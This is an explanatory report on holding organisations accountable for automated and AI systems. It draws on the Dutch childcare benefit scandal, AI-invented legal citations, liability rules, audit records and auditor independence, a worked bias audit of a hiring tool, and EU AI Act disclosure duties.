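A well-documented failure of accountability for an automated system happened in the Netherlands, a country with independent courts, an ombudsman and a free press. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the Dutch tax authority used a risk classification model to score applications for childcare benefit by how likely they were to be inaccurate. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship, according to DutchNews (2021). Civil servants checked the highest-scoring applications but could not see what had raised their scores.

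The model influenced whom officials checked, but what happened next depended on the law and official policy, which were both harsh. DutchNews (2023) reports that officials wrongly assumed parents were committing fraud when they had made minor mistakes, such as sending a document late. A small error could force a family to repay a whole year's benefit, sometimes tens of thousands of euros. Bouwmeester (2023), in *System failure in the digital welfare state*, cites an estimate that the authority wrongly treated 26,000 recipients as deliberate frauds. A fairer model would have spread the checks more evenly, but the families it selected would still have faced ruinous repayment demands.

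Parents could object to the tax authority and then appeal to the administrative courts, MPs could question ministers, and the national ombudsman could investigate. But they often lacked the information they needed. Many parents could not find out what they had done wrong, and some who asked for their files received pages of blacked-out text. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, then a legal adviser at the tax authority and now the state secretary in charge of compensation, wrote a memo warning that the authority had acted wrongly and should compensate parents. Her superiors did not follow her advice.

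The courts could ask questions and overturn decisions, but for years they accepted the authority's view that the law required full repayment. The highest administrative court did not abandon that view until October 2019. *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"), the Dutch House of Representatives' 2024 committee of inquiry report, concluded that the administrative courts had known of the devastating results and ignored them.

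The committee also severely criticised parliament. MPs had passed poor laws, failed to repair them and pushed for tougher action against fraud. Because parliament had helped to make the policy, a thorough investigation would also expose its own mistakes. Bovens's model does not reveal this weakness by itself. The Dutch parliament met every condition for a forum on paper, since it could demand information, question ministers and bring down a government.

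The government was eventually held to account because journalists, a few MPs and the parents kept asking questions. A first parliamentary committee published *Unprecedented Injustice* in December 2020, and the cabinet resigned in January 2021. The later committee of inquiry held 40 public hearings in 2023. Witnesses had to attend and answered under oath, so they could be prosecuted for lying.

The consequences for those in charge were modest. Mark Rutte resigned as prime minister, but he won the election two months later and led the next government. Prosecutors decided against a criminal investigation of the tax authority. The data protection regulator fined it €2.75 million, which transferred public money within the state. OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories?* says the scandal seems to be a model of political accountability only "at first glance".

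Taxpayers have paid most of the bill. In the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), the government told MPs that the recovery operation had cost about €6.9 billion by the end of 2025, all from general budget funds. It had recognised 43,753 victims, who receive at least €30,000 each and about €40,400 on average after a full assessment. These basic payments came to just over €1.7 billion, a quarter of the total. The rest has gone on the operation's other work, such as clearing debts, paying for further damage and employing the staff who assess claims.

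The government has set aside up to €11.6 billion and wants to finish by the end of 2027. Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) reports that it will probably miss that date, and that each extra year costs about €200 million.

Kun's final stage, in which people change the system, is the least complete. The committee of inquiry warned in 2024 that the patterns behind the scandal persisted and that it could happen again.

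### What courts and clients have settled

Holding a single user to account is easier, because one organisation or professional has usually put their name to the result. An early example is the Canadian case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot wrongly told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction afterwards, and the airline refused to pay. Before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected that argument, found the airline negligent, and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

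Customers can cite the case for the clear principle that a company is responsible for what its chatbot tells them, just as it is for the rest of its website. Willison (2026) quotes a passage that gives a good reason for this rule. If companies could blame faulty AI for their mistakes, they would have an incentive to replace human writers, lawyers and doctors with it.

But the tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts. Moffatt won because he had relied on a false statement and lost money, while a job applicant whom a tool ranked too low has no such statement to point to. The tribunal also did not learn why the chatbot was wrong, because Air Canada gave it no evidence about how the software worked.

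Lawyers who cite invented cases provide far more examples. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, the French researcher Damien Charlotin records decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. He had identified 2,334 cases by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The quarterly numbers for 2026 fell from 462 to 435 and then 376, with 117 so far in the last quarter. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI tools.

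Some of that decline may be due to a delay in finding cases. The four figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026. But eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) reported that the database held only 690 cases in mid-December 2025. Charlotin seems to have found many older cases since then, so the counts for recent quarters will probably grow as well.

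In most entries, no lawyer was punished. Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal data, analysed the database in October 2026 and found 1,492 American cases. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of them and lawyers for 587. Only 116 of the lawyers' cases, about a fifth, carried a professional sanction such as a suspension. Where a lawyer had to pay money, the median amount was $3,000. Nobody knows how many filings with invented citations went unnoticed.

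These cases come close to Bovens's full model. A lawyer has to sign a filing, and the judge can demand an explanation and punish a bad one. The explanation also affects the penalty. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that made the problem famous, ChatGPT had invented six court decisions. Two New York lawyers at first stood by them and sent the court copies, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and stressed that they had persisted in defending the decisions. In 2026 a federal appeals court fined another lawyer $2,500 and told her that she would probably have received a lighter sanction if she had been candid.

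Opposing lawyers also have a reason to check each other's citations. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a federal judge in New York ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations. When an employer ranks job applicants, the applicants have nobody with similar skill and motive to check the ranking.

The courts have settled that lawyers must verify what they file, whichever tool they used, but not how to repair the damage to others when lawyers fail to do so. New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer over police testimony that ChatGPT had invented in a murder appeal (The Jerusalem Post, *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*), though a fine does not by itself give the client a properly argued appeal.

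The problem extends beyond lawyers. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 that involved undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). In one, a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with the mother in an assault case and asked for a victim statement that would achieve "the highest sentence". The Court of Appeal condemned the practice, but the offender's four-year sentence stood. The police force took the officer off frontline duty.

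Clients can act as forums without going to court. In 2025 the consultancy Deloitte delivered a report to Australia's employment department on an automated system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. The contract was worth about A$440,000. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report contained references to publications that did not exist and an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed that it had used a GPT-4o model, and agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee.

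The refund showed that a client can refuse to pay in full for careless work, as clients could before AI. It set no legal precedent because the two sides settled privately. The department said the report's substance and recommendations had not changed. It was also lucky that an outsider read the footnotes, because it had already accepted and published the report. The jobseekers affected by the penalty system had no say in the settlement.

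### The problem of many hands

In most of these cases the forum knew whom to question, but that can be unclear when several parties contributed to the harm. Suppose a hiring tool discriminates after the provider trained it on unrepresentative data, the employer used it for jobs it was never tested on, and the recruiter approved its ranking after 30 seconds per application. Each can truthfully say that the harm would not have happened without the others. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands, a phrase from the political theorist Dennis Thompson. He writes that an organisation's conduct often results from "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions".

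Bovens describes four ways for a forum to decide whom to hold responsible. It can hold the organisation as a whole to account, which avoids working out who did what, but then shareholders or taxpayers bear the cost. It can hold the person at the top responsible, though that person may have known nothing about the decision. It can hold any member responsible for the whole group's conduct, which is quick but usually unfair. Or it can judge each person by their own contribution, which is fairest but takes the most work, because someone has to reconstruct what everyone did.

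He had public bodies in mind. With AI the hands often belong to separate companies, so treating the employer as a single actor still leaves out the provider, as the legal cases show. Research tools sold specifically to lawyers also invent material, at rates of 17% to 33% according to a 2025 article cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Newer versions may do better, but the lawyer who signed the filing, not the provider, has to explain the errors to the judge.

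Courts divide the blame between lawyers and their firms differently. In *Mata*, the judge made the two lawyers and their firm jointly liable. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a later case in which the firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees, so the court spared the firm and ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 himself. He chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, which makes the result easier to accept. The same reasoning would be harsh on a junior employee who had attended the training but had no time to check anything.

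An employer can use its contract with the provider to require disclosure of test results, evidence when someone complains, and payment for claims caused by defects in the tool. This needs no new law. But the provider will charge for the extra risk, and a small employer will usually have to accept standard terms that limit the provider's liability to little more than the price of the software. The applicant is not a party to the contract, so it mainly determines which company bears the loss after she has won her claim.

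Under **joint liability**, each party owes the victim the full amount, and whoever pays can recover a share from the others. Suppose a tribunal awards an applicant £20,000 and finds the provider 60% at fault and the employer 40%. If each owes only its own share and the provider has gone bankrupt, she receives £8,000. With joint liability she can collect all £20,000 from the employer, who must bear the provider's £12,000 as well. EU data protection law already works this way when several organisations are responsible for the same damage. The cost falls on whoever is solvent and easy to sue, even if they were more careful, which may make employers reluctant to buy from small providers.

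British banks have to name a senior manager for each important area of the business, and regulators can penalise that person for failing to take reasonable steps. The rule also covers work done by suppliers. In 2018 the bank TSB moved to a new computer system, and many customers lost access to their accounts. In 2023 a regulator fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 for failing to supervise the supplier properly.

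An organisation that copies this arrangement for AI has to pay for the executive's time, staff and insurance, and give the executive the power to refuse or withdraw a tool. Otherwise the executive becomes a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for failures they had little control over.

Joint liability helps the applicant most, because she doesn't have to prove how much each company was at fault. Holding a named executive accountable does more to prevent the harm, because that person has a strong reason to ask how the provider tested the tool before the employer buys it. The two can be combined, but neither helps an applicant who cannot show that the tool harmed her.

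### Appeal and redress

A wrongly rejected applicant needs an appeal that can change the decision before the employer fills the job, because punishing the employer does not get her reconsidered. At a minimum, the employer has to tell her how to appeal and pass her application to someone who did not make the original decision and has authority to reverse it. Given the evidence on automation bias, that person should read the application before seeing the ranking.

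The time needed to hear appeals is manageable. If 5% of the 888 unsuccessful applicants appeal and each appeal takes an hour, the employer needs about 44 hours, or a little over a week of one person's time. A larger difficulty is that appeals reveal only the mistakes that people notice and are confident enough to challenge. An employer that upholds an appeal should therefore look for other applicants whom the tool marked down for the same reason.

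European law gives affected people part of what accountability requires after a decision. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, someone subject to a significant decision made solely by automated means can usually ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the result. An employer might try to avoid the rule by having a recruiter approve every ranking. The EU's highest court made that harder in 2023 when it ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if another company relies heavily on it. For most high-risk systems, the AI Act adds a right to an explanation from the deployer when a decision seriously affects someone, but it does not require the deployer to reconsider the decision.

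The Dutch compensation scheme shows how hard it is to repair harm after a decision has been made. A quick first check rejected 14,805 parents whom the full assessment later recognised as victims, about a third of everyone recognised by the end of 2025. Decisions on objections have also been slow. The law allows 12 weeks when an advisory committee is involved, plus one six-week extension, but the committee stage alone has taken 21 weeks on average. Judges have imposed 17,937 deadlines on the compensation agency for making decisions, and it missed 14,083 of them, nearly four in five.

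The scheme also seems to have made the opposite mistake. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reports an investigation by the newspaper NRC, in which seven people who had worked closely on the assessments said that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. At a minimum of €30,000 each, that would be at least €600 million. About 24,000 genuine victims would remain, close to the earlier estimate of 26,000, although the two figures may not count the same people.

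The ministry will not ask for the money back. According to NRC, senior officials and politicians had ignored several internal warnings about the problem, and genuine victims waited longer for help as a result.

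## What must be recorded and tested for an audit to be possible?

An appeal, a tribunal hearing and a regulator's inspection all depend on records made before the dispute began. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, define an audit as a systematic, independent evaluation based on evidence, usually of whether an organisation or system complies with a law or standard. They distinguish auditability from explainability. An auditor can find out whether a ranking tool favours younger applicants without understanding how it works, as long as the employer has kept the applications, the scores and the decisions.

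### The records an auditor needs

Suppose an applicant complains that the tool ranked her 412th out of 900 and that the recruiter rejected her without reading her application. An auditor needs six kinds of record to check this.

| Record | Example | Use to the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Version 3.2, installed on 4 March | Test the software that ranked her, not its successor |
| Input | Her application as the tool received it | Look for errors, such as a missing page, and run the case again |
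| Output | Score 61, rank 412 | Compare her score with those of similar applicants |
| Human action and reason | Rejected: "no accounting qualification" | Check whether the reason is true |
| Time | Opened at 10:14:05, rejected at 10:14:31 | Measure how long the review took |
| Configuration changes | On 10 March a manager raised the score needed to avoid a "not recommended" label from 55 to 65 | Separate the effect of the employer's settings from that of the model |

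The last row matters most, because without it the auditor might blame the provider for the label. Her score of 61 would have cleared the old threshold, so the label came from the employer's new setting rather than from a change in the model. The times show that the recruiter spent 26 seconds on the application. That doesn't prove carelessness, since a missing qualification can take seconds to spot, but the auditor can open the application and check whether the qualification was missing.

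An auditor needs the stored output even if they can run the case again, because a tool built on a large language model may score the same application differently the second time.

Published lists of log fields cover most of this table, but often omit the reason for a decision. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026) describes software that finds gaps in compliance with the EU AI Act. It checks for the system's identity, the time, a reference to the input, the output, the operator's identity, any risk flags, and a link to the system version. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) quotes a security standard from the non-profit OWASP that requires logs of certain sensitive actions to record who approved them, when, and with what result. An auditor could learn from either set of fields that the recruiter rejected someone, but not why.

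*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* proposes a fuller record of the human side, including when authority passed from one party to another, when someone checked the output, how people corrected mistakes, and who owned the final decision. The paper argues that this is needed because many serious failures come from confused roles and poor oversight rather than from a single bad output. The evidence is still thin, consisting of an invented hiring process and a rereading of the Air Canada chatbot case.

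Recording a reason for each of 900 applications, at 20 seconds each, would also add five hours to the recruiter's work. If her employer allows one day for the whole task, she will probably paste the same phrase into every box. It would be more useful to ask her for a reason whenever she departs from the ranking and in a random sample of the cases where she follows it.

Some of the evidence has to come from outside the log. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that "an organizational chart is not an oversight control." It advises deployers to document the reviewer's name, what that person may decide, what should prompt them to intervene, whom they should alert, and what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

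### The legal minimum in the EU, and the conflict with privacy

The AI Act requires much less than this. Providers must build high-risk systems that can record events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. The logs must help people to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system after its sale and during use. Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. It has no such list for hiring tools, so it does not expressly require a log to name the recruiter or give her reason.

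The deployer must keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and longer if the system's purpose requires it. An employer that uses the tool through the provider's website may hold almost none. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* shows that the provider has a matching six-month duty for the logs it controls, so the employer needs a contract that gives it access to them. Even then, an applicant who is rejected in January and first learns of the tool in August may find that both companies have deleted the evidence, perhaps lawfully.

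*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a record can meet the literal requirements of the logging duty without showing that effective oversight was possible. A file of 900 scores and 900 clicks on "approve" would be an example.

Keeping more records for longer conflicts with privacy. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), organisations may keep personal data only as long as they need them, and job applications contain a lot of personal data. The AI Act allows data protection law to override its six-month minimum for keeping logs but does not explain when that would happen. In January 2026 the EU's data protection bodies, the EDPB and EDPS, said they would issue joint guidelines with the European Commission later that year on how the two laws apply together.

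An employer can reduce the conflict by replacing names with codes, storing the key separately, and deleting everything on a fixed date unless someone has complained. It should be careful about deleting the applications before the log to save space or reduce risk, because the remaining log would show that the tool scored something, but nobody could check the score.

The recruiter has privacy interests too. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company that added logging to its AI product to find faults and to comply with Article 12. The logs identified the client organisation using the product but not the individual who checked the results. Recording individuals would have required changes to the login and logging systems and might have conflicted with data privacy. Staff also have a practical reason to worry, because a manager can use the times in the log to press a recruiter to work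 faster, as well as to prove that she reviewed applications carefully.

Technical standards may settle some of these details. *EU AI Act* (2025), by the German engineering association VDE, summarises draft standards that would have systems log human interventions as well as routine operation, and record user identities where privacy permits. But Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported in June that the international logging standard was still a final draft and that its European counterpart had only reached public comment.

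### Procedures, models and uses

Auditors may use the same records to answer different questions. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) describes a scheme by Jakob Mökander and colleagues that divides the auditing of generative AI into governance, model and application audits. The division also works for the hiring tool.

A governance audit examines an organisation's procedures, such as who may buy a tool, who must approve a new threshold and who handles complaints. A model audit tests the software itself. The auditor might submit pairs of applications that are identical except for the name and check whether the scores differ. An application audit examines one use of the model, here this employer's ranking of accountants, including the threshold it uses and the recruiter's excessive workload.

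A good result in one of these audits is weak evidence of a good result in the others. The tool that the provider tested on warehouse workers could pass a model audit on warehouse applications and still rank accountants badly. An employer could pass a governance audit because its policy requires human review, even though the recruiter has 30 seconds to review each application.

It also matters whether the auditor works for the organisation. In 2020 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues published an influential procedure for internal audits of AI, in which a company's own staff examine a system before its release. They can see the code and training data, and can stop a bad product before it harms anyone. In 2022 Raji and another group of colleagues studied outside audits and concluded that audits were unlikely to make anyone accountable without rules on who may audit and what they may see.

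Verma and colleagues describe the same trade-off. Outsiders rarely learn the results of internal audits and tend not to trust them. External audits are more credible, but one done after release may come too late to prevent harm. It makes sense to audit a hiring tool both ways, internally before the employer starts using it and externally once there are real decisions to examine.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

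An external auditor may still depend on the organisation it audits. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) grade auditors from 0 to 3 by who controls them. Organisations that review themselves get 0, and a second team under the same management gets 1. A separate firm paid by the audited organisation gets 2, which is how most third-party audits of algorithms work today. An auditor gets 3 only if someone other than the audited organisation appoints and pays it, and it has an enforceable right of access.

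They also grade the evidence by who could have altered it undetected. Logs that the provider controls get only a 1, and higher grades require cryptographic protection. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of its individual grades. This rule is crude, since a regulator and the company's own second team would both get a 1 if they relied on the provider's logs. It is still a useful warning to anyone who trusts a report because of who issued it.

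Unaltered evidence can still be incomplete. If a log covers only the applicants whom the tool recommended, an auditor cannot use it to study the rejections. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want every important record to state which cases it covers, what the organisation left out and why.

If an organisation picks and pays its auditor, a strict auditor risks losing the job the next year. The best evidence comes from an experiment published in 2013, in which the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues studied industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat that had to hire outside auditors to measure their emissions. Under the usual arrangement, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. The experimenters assigned auditors to some plants at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. The auditors assigned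 this way reported much more truthfully, and the plants reduced their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't isolate the effect of payment. A chimney's emissions are also easier to recheck than a hiring tool, where experts may disagree about the right measure. But if auditors misreport something as measurable as smoke, they may well do the same where they have more room for judgement.

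*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes safeguards for audits of leading AI companies that would also suit hiring tools. Auditors would disclose financial relationships, work on standard terms so that companies could not shop around for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between industry and audit jobs. They would also choose their own tests instead of confirming the company's.

Hiring tools in the EU may not need an independent assessment at all. Of the sensitive uses listed in the AI Act, the 2026 amendments mention only biometric systems as a category for the outside bodies that assess compliance. The provider of a ranking tool can assess its own compliance.

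Auditors who use AI themselves may lack independence in a different way, because their software may share a model with the system under audit and make the same mistakes. If each misses a share p of the faults, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that both miss is

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p).

Suppose two auditors each miss 20% of faults. If their errors are uncorrelated, only 4% of faults escape both. With a correlation of 0.5, 12% do, and with perfect correlation, 20% do, so the second auditor adds nothing. Adding more copies of the same auditor helps little. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that, at a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of auditors are equivalent to at most two independent ones.

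### A worked bias audit

A common test of a hiring tool compares how often it selects people from different groups. Suppose 800 of the 900 applicants stated their ethnic group, 500 of them in group A and 300 in group B. The tool recommended 200 applicants from group A for a full reading (40%) and 90 from group B (30%). The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group:

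0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75.

That is below the 0.80 threshold of the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from guidelines that US federal agencies issued in 1978. A ratio below the threshold is generally a sign that a selection method puts a group at a disadvantage. It is a reason to investigate but does not by itself establish unlawful discrimination. Six more recommendations in group B would have raised the ratio to 0.80.

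The auditor should next ask how easily chance could have produced the gap. The usual test divides the difference between the two rates by its standard error, which is roughly how much the difference would vary by chance if the tool treated both groups alike. The tool recommended 290 of the 800 applicants, or 36.25%, so

z = (0.40 − 0.30) / √[0.3625 × 0.6375 × (1/500 + 1/300)] ≈ 2.85.

(A version of the formula that uses each group's own rate gives 2.91.) Statisticians conventionally take a z above 1.96 as evidence of a real difference. If the tool treated the groups alike, a gap this large in either direction would appear about four times in a thousand.

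A small employer's tool might have a tenth of these numbers, recommending 20 of 50 applicants from group A and 9 of 30 from group B. The impact ratio is still 0.75, but z falls to 0.9, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time. Recommending one more applicant from group B would raise the ratio to 0.83, and the tool would pass.

Very large numbers cause the opposite problem, as the last row of the table shows. The final column gives the 95% confidence interval, a range of ratios reasonably compatible with the data.

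| Recommended from group A | Recommended from group B | Impact ratio | z | Range for the ratio |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 200 of 500 | 90 of 300 | 0.75 | 2.85 | 0.61 to 0.92 |
| 20 of 50 | 9 of 30 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.39 to 1.43 |
| 20,000 of 50,000 | 10,800 of 30,000 | 0.90 | 11.3 | 0.88 to 0.92 |

The tool in the last row passes the four-fifths rule comfortably, but the difference between the groups is almost certainly real, and 1,200 fewer people from group B got a recommendation than would have at group A's rate. In the first row, the data are good evidence that the tool selects the groups at different rates, but they don't establish whether its long-run ratio is below four-fifths, because the range includes 0.80. The small employer in the middle row has not shown that its tool is fair, because its data are consistent with both severe disadvantage and none.

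Under the 1978 guidelines, a smaller gap can matter if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, and a larger one may not if the numbers are small. An auditor who reports only the ratio, or only whether it passed, leaves out the information needed to apply these exceptions.

### What the impact ratio leaves out

The ratio does not measure validity, meaning whether the scores predict who will do the job well. A tool that chose applicants by lottery would have a ratio close to 1 and be useless to the employer, while a ratio of 0.75 might result from requiring a licence that the job really needs. To judge validity, the auditor needs to compare scores with later performance, but the employer has performance data only for the people it hired.

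The audit above covers only the tool's recommendations, not the recruiter's decisions. The auditor should also calculate the ratio for the people the recruiter chose to interview, since her overrides could have narrowed or widened the gap.

The 100 applicants who did not state their group could also change the result. Suppose the tool recommended 40 of them. If those 40 all belonged to group A and the other 60 to group B, the true rates would be 44% for group A and 25% for group B, a ratio of 0.56. If the 40 belonged to group B and the 60 to group A, group B would have the higher rate, at 38% against 36%. Both extremes are unlikely, but the auditor cannot rule out a wide range of results between them from the 800 known cases. Guessing ethnicity from names would fill the gap with data that are partly wrong.

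The GDPR restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity, religion and health, which has given European employers a legal reason not to collect it. (Sex and age are not on the restricted list.) The AI Act originally gave providers of high-risk systems a limited permission to use sensitive data to find and correct bias. In 2026 the European Union extended that permission to deployers, if they strictly need the sensitive data and cannot find and correct the bias with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. Deployers must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias or when the retention period ends, whichever comes first. The change does not oblige them to test for bias.

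The condition that other parties may not receive or access the sensitive data could make external audits difficult. Read literally, it would keep an outside auditor from seeing the data behind the impact ratio, so the employer would have to calculate the ratio itself. An employer might argue that an auditor working under its instructions is not another party, but the text does not cover this case.

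Pooling data from several employers solves the problem of small numbers, but it can hide disparities at individual employers. Suppose two employers use the same tool, and each has 200 applicants from group A and 200 from group B. At the first employer, the tool selects 100 applicants from group A and 60 from group B, so the ratio of group B's selection rate to group A's is 0.60. At the second, the figures are reversed. Together, the two employers select 160 of 400 applicants from each group, so the pooled ratio is 1.00.

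Pooling data from several employers can also create a gap between groups where none exists. Suppose one employer selects half of the applicants from each group and another selects a tenth. If most of group A applies to the first and most of group B to the second, the pooled selection rates will differ sharply, even though each employer selects both groups at the same rate. New York City's rules for its compulsory bias audits allow pooled data in some circumstances, so readers of such an audit should check whose applicants it counted.

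### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Some providers may also offer employers a certificate instead of test results. CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 42001* sets out requirements for establishing, maintaining and improving an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines through which an organisation manages its AI. Certification is therefore a governance audit. The auditor interviews staff and samples documents to check whether the organisation has an AI policy, gives named people responsibility, assesses risks and effects on people, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds.

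The certifier does not calculate an impact ratio for the hiring tool or establish that its rankings are accurate. A certified provider could still sell a tool that discriminates, although the required monitoring should make it more likely that somebody notices. The organisation also chooses which activities the certificate covers, and can leave out some of the standard's suggested controls with a justification. The certificate may cover a different product, so a buyer should read the statement of scope before relying on it.

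An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate also does not prove compliance with the AI Act. European standards bodies are still adopting the standard, and CEN has scheduled publication of the European version for January 2028, a month after the Act's rules for hiring tools begin to apply.

In July 2025, about a year and a half after ISO/IEC 42001, ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets extra requirements for the bodies that audit against the earlier standard. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), the British edition, explains that auditors in this new certification market need specific criteria for competence. The new standard also builds on existing requirements for impartiality. But the organisation seeking the certificate normally chooses and pays the certifier, the same arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat.

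### How good are AI audits?

The evidence so far suggests that the field has many proposed audit methods but few settled ones. Davis and colleagues screened 4,259 documents and analysed the 58 on auditing AI as part of a larger system, including the people and software around it. Nearly two-thirds proposed or outlined an audit method rather than applying an existing one. Fewer than half used the word "auditor", and those that did often did not indicate the auditor's position or qualifications. Together, the 58 documents assessed 33 different qualities, so two audits of the same hiring tool could assess largely different qualities.

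Some audits also tested less than they claimed. One set out to audit systems for detecting melanoma, a skin cancer, but measured only the model's performance, such as the share of cancers it detected. The result would have been the same even if dermatologists had ignored the model's warnings. Davis and colleagues contrast this with aviation, where auditors are independent, follow a recognised standard and test the whole system when the requirement applies to all of it.

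Their search ended in November 2024 and covered published documents, so it can't show how often commercial auditors miss faults today. It does suggest looking first at oversight, meaning whether the people in charge had clear authority and could use it. Only four of the 58 documents assessed oversight, while 69% covered technical performance.

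## What must be disclosed, to whom, and does disclosure help?

An audit is of little use to a rejected applicant who doesn't know that the employer used a ranking tool. Carnegie Mellon University's *Transparency and Accountability* describes a 2015 study in which 62% of Facebook users were similarly unaware that software chose which posts they saw. Some had blamed their friends for posts that never appeared. Learning about the software upset the users at first, but at a later follow-up they were about as satisfied with Facebook as before, used it more actively and felt more in control.

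Those users learned only that the software existed. An organisation can also disclose what a system is for, how well it works, why it gave a particular result, and who is accountable for it.

| What the organisation discloses | Who needs it most | Example from the hiring case |
|---|---|---|
| That it uses AI | Affected people and the public | "Software ranks applications before a recruiter reads them" |
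| What the system is for and how well it works | Operators and regulators | Test results for each type of job and age group |
| Why it gave this result | The affected person and the operator | "The tool found no accounting qualification" |
| Who answers for it | Affected people and regulators | The name and address of the person who handles appeals |

A job applicant can read a notice in ten seconds, but a recruiter who may have to overrule the hiring tool needs much more information. Radiologists in one study wanted to know how an AI system for cancer prognosis compared with human experts, which cases it tended to get wrong, and whether it used information they did not have. A regulator needs the test results and enough documentation to check them. A list of which organisations use such tools, and for what, is more useful to the public than the details of one decision, because voters and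 customers may object to the whole practice.

Even operators sometimes lack basic information about the tools they use. Carnegie Mellon University mentions hiring managers who did not know that a screening tool was discarding many of their applicants.

### Notices under the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that providers of chatbots and similar systems must make sure people know from the start that they are dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. Providers of generative AI must put machine-readable marks in its output, although systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply.

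Deployers must tell people when a system is used to infer their emotions or sort them by bodily features. They must also label deepfakes, as well as AI-generated text that informs the public about matters of public interest. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

Article 50 mostly requires the first kind of disclosure. A notice about emotion recognition, for example, need not explain what the system is for. The duty to identify chatbots does not cover systems that work only in the background. If a chatbot interviews the applicant, its provider must make sure she knows it is a chatbot, but Article 50 does not require anyone to tell her about the ranking tool.

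Deployers need not label AI-generated text on matters of public interest if a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it and either someone with relevant knowledge has reviewed its substance or an editor has exercised control over it. A spell-check does not count as review. The exemption gives organisations a reason to check what they publish, but readers cannot tell whether unlabelled text was written by a person, generated by AI and properly reviewed, or generated by AI and should have been labelled.

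Labelling some content may lead people to trust unlabelled content more than they should. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes earlier research in which people found unlabelled items more credible when other items carried a warning, even after researchers had explained the labelling policy. That research used warnings about disputed content, so AI labels may have a weaker effect.

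The notice that would help the rejected applicant is the one that Article 26 requires for high-risk systems, but that duty does not apply to hiring tools until December 2027. Even then, the law firm COBALT points out, the new requirements will cover systems already on the market only if their design changes substantially, and the amending regulation does not define "substantially". An employer that keeps using an older tool may therefore owe applicants no notice under the Act. (New York City already requires notices for some hiring tools.)

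### The right to an explanation

According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the article lets a person ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. This applies only if the decision rests on the output of a listed high-risk system, has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Systems for running critical infrastructure, such as power and water supplies, are exempt.

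It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. *Article 86*, a page on artificialintelligenceact.eu written before the 2026 amendments, gives a starting date of 2 August 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists the rules for classifying systems as high-risk among the provisions the amendments postponed, but not Article 86 itself. An employer could argue that no hiring tool counts as high-risk until those rules apply in December 2027, and so the right covers nothing until then.

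Article 86 also applies only where no other EU law grants the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, takes this to refer mainly to the GDPR, which covers significant decisions made solely by automated means. Article 86 therefore matters most when a person makes the final decision with a tool's help, as the recruiter does.

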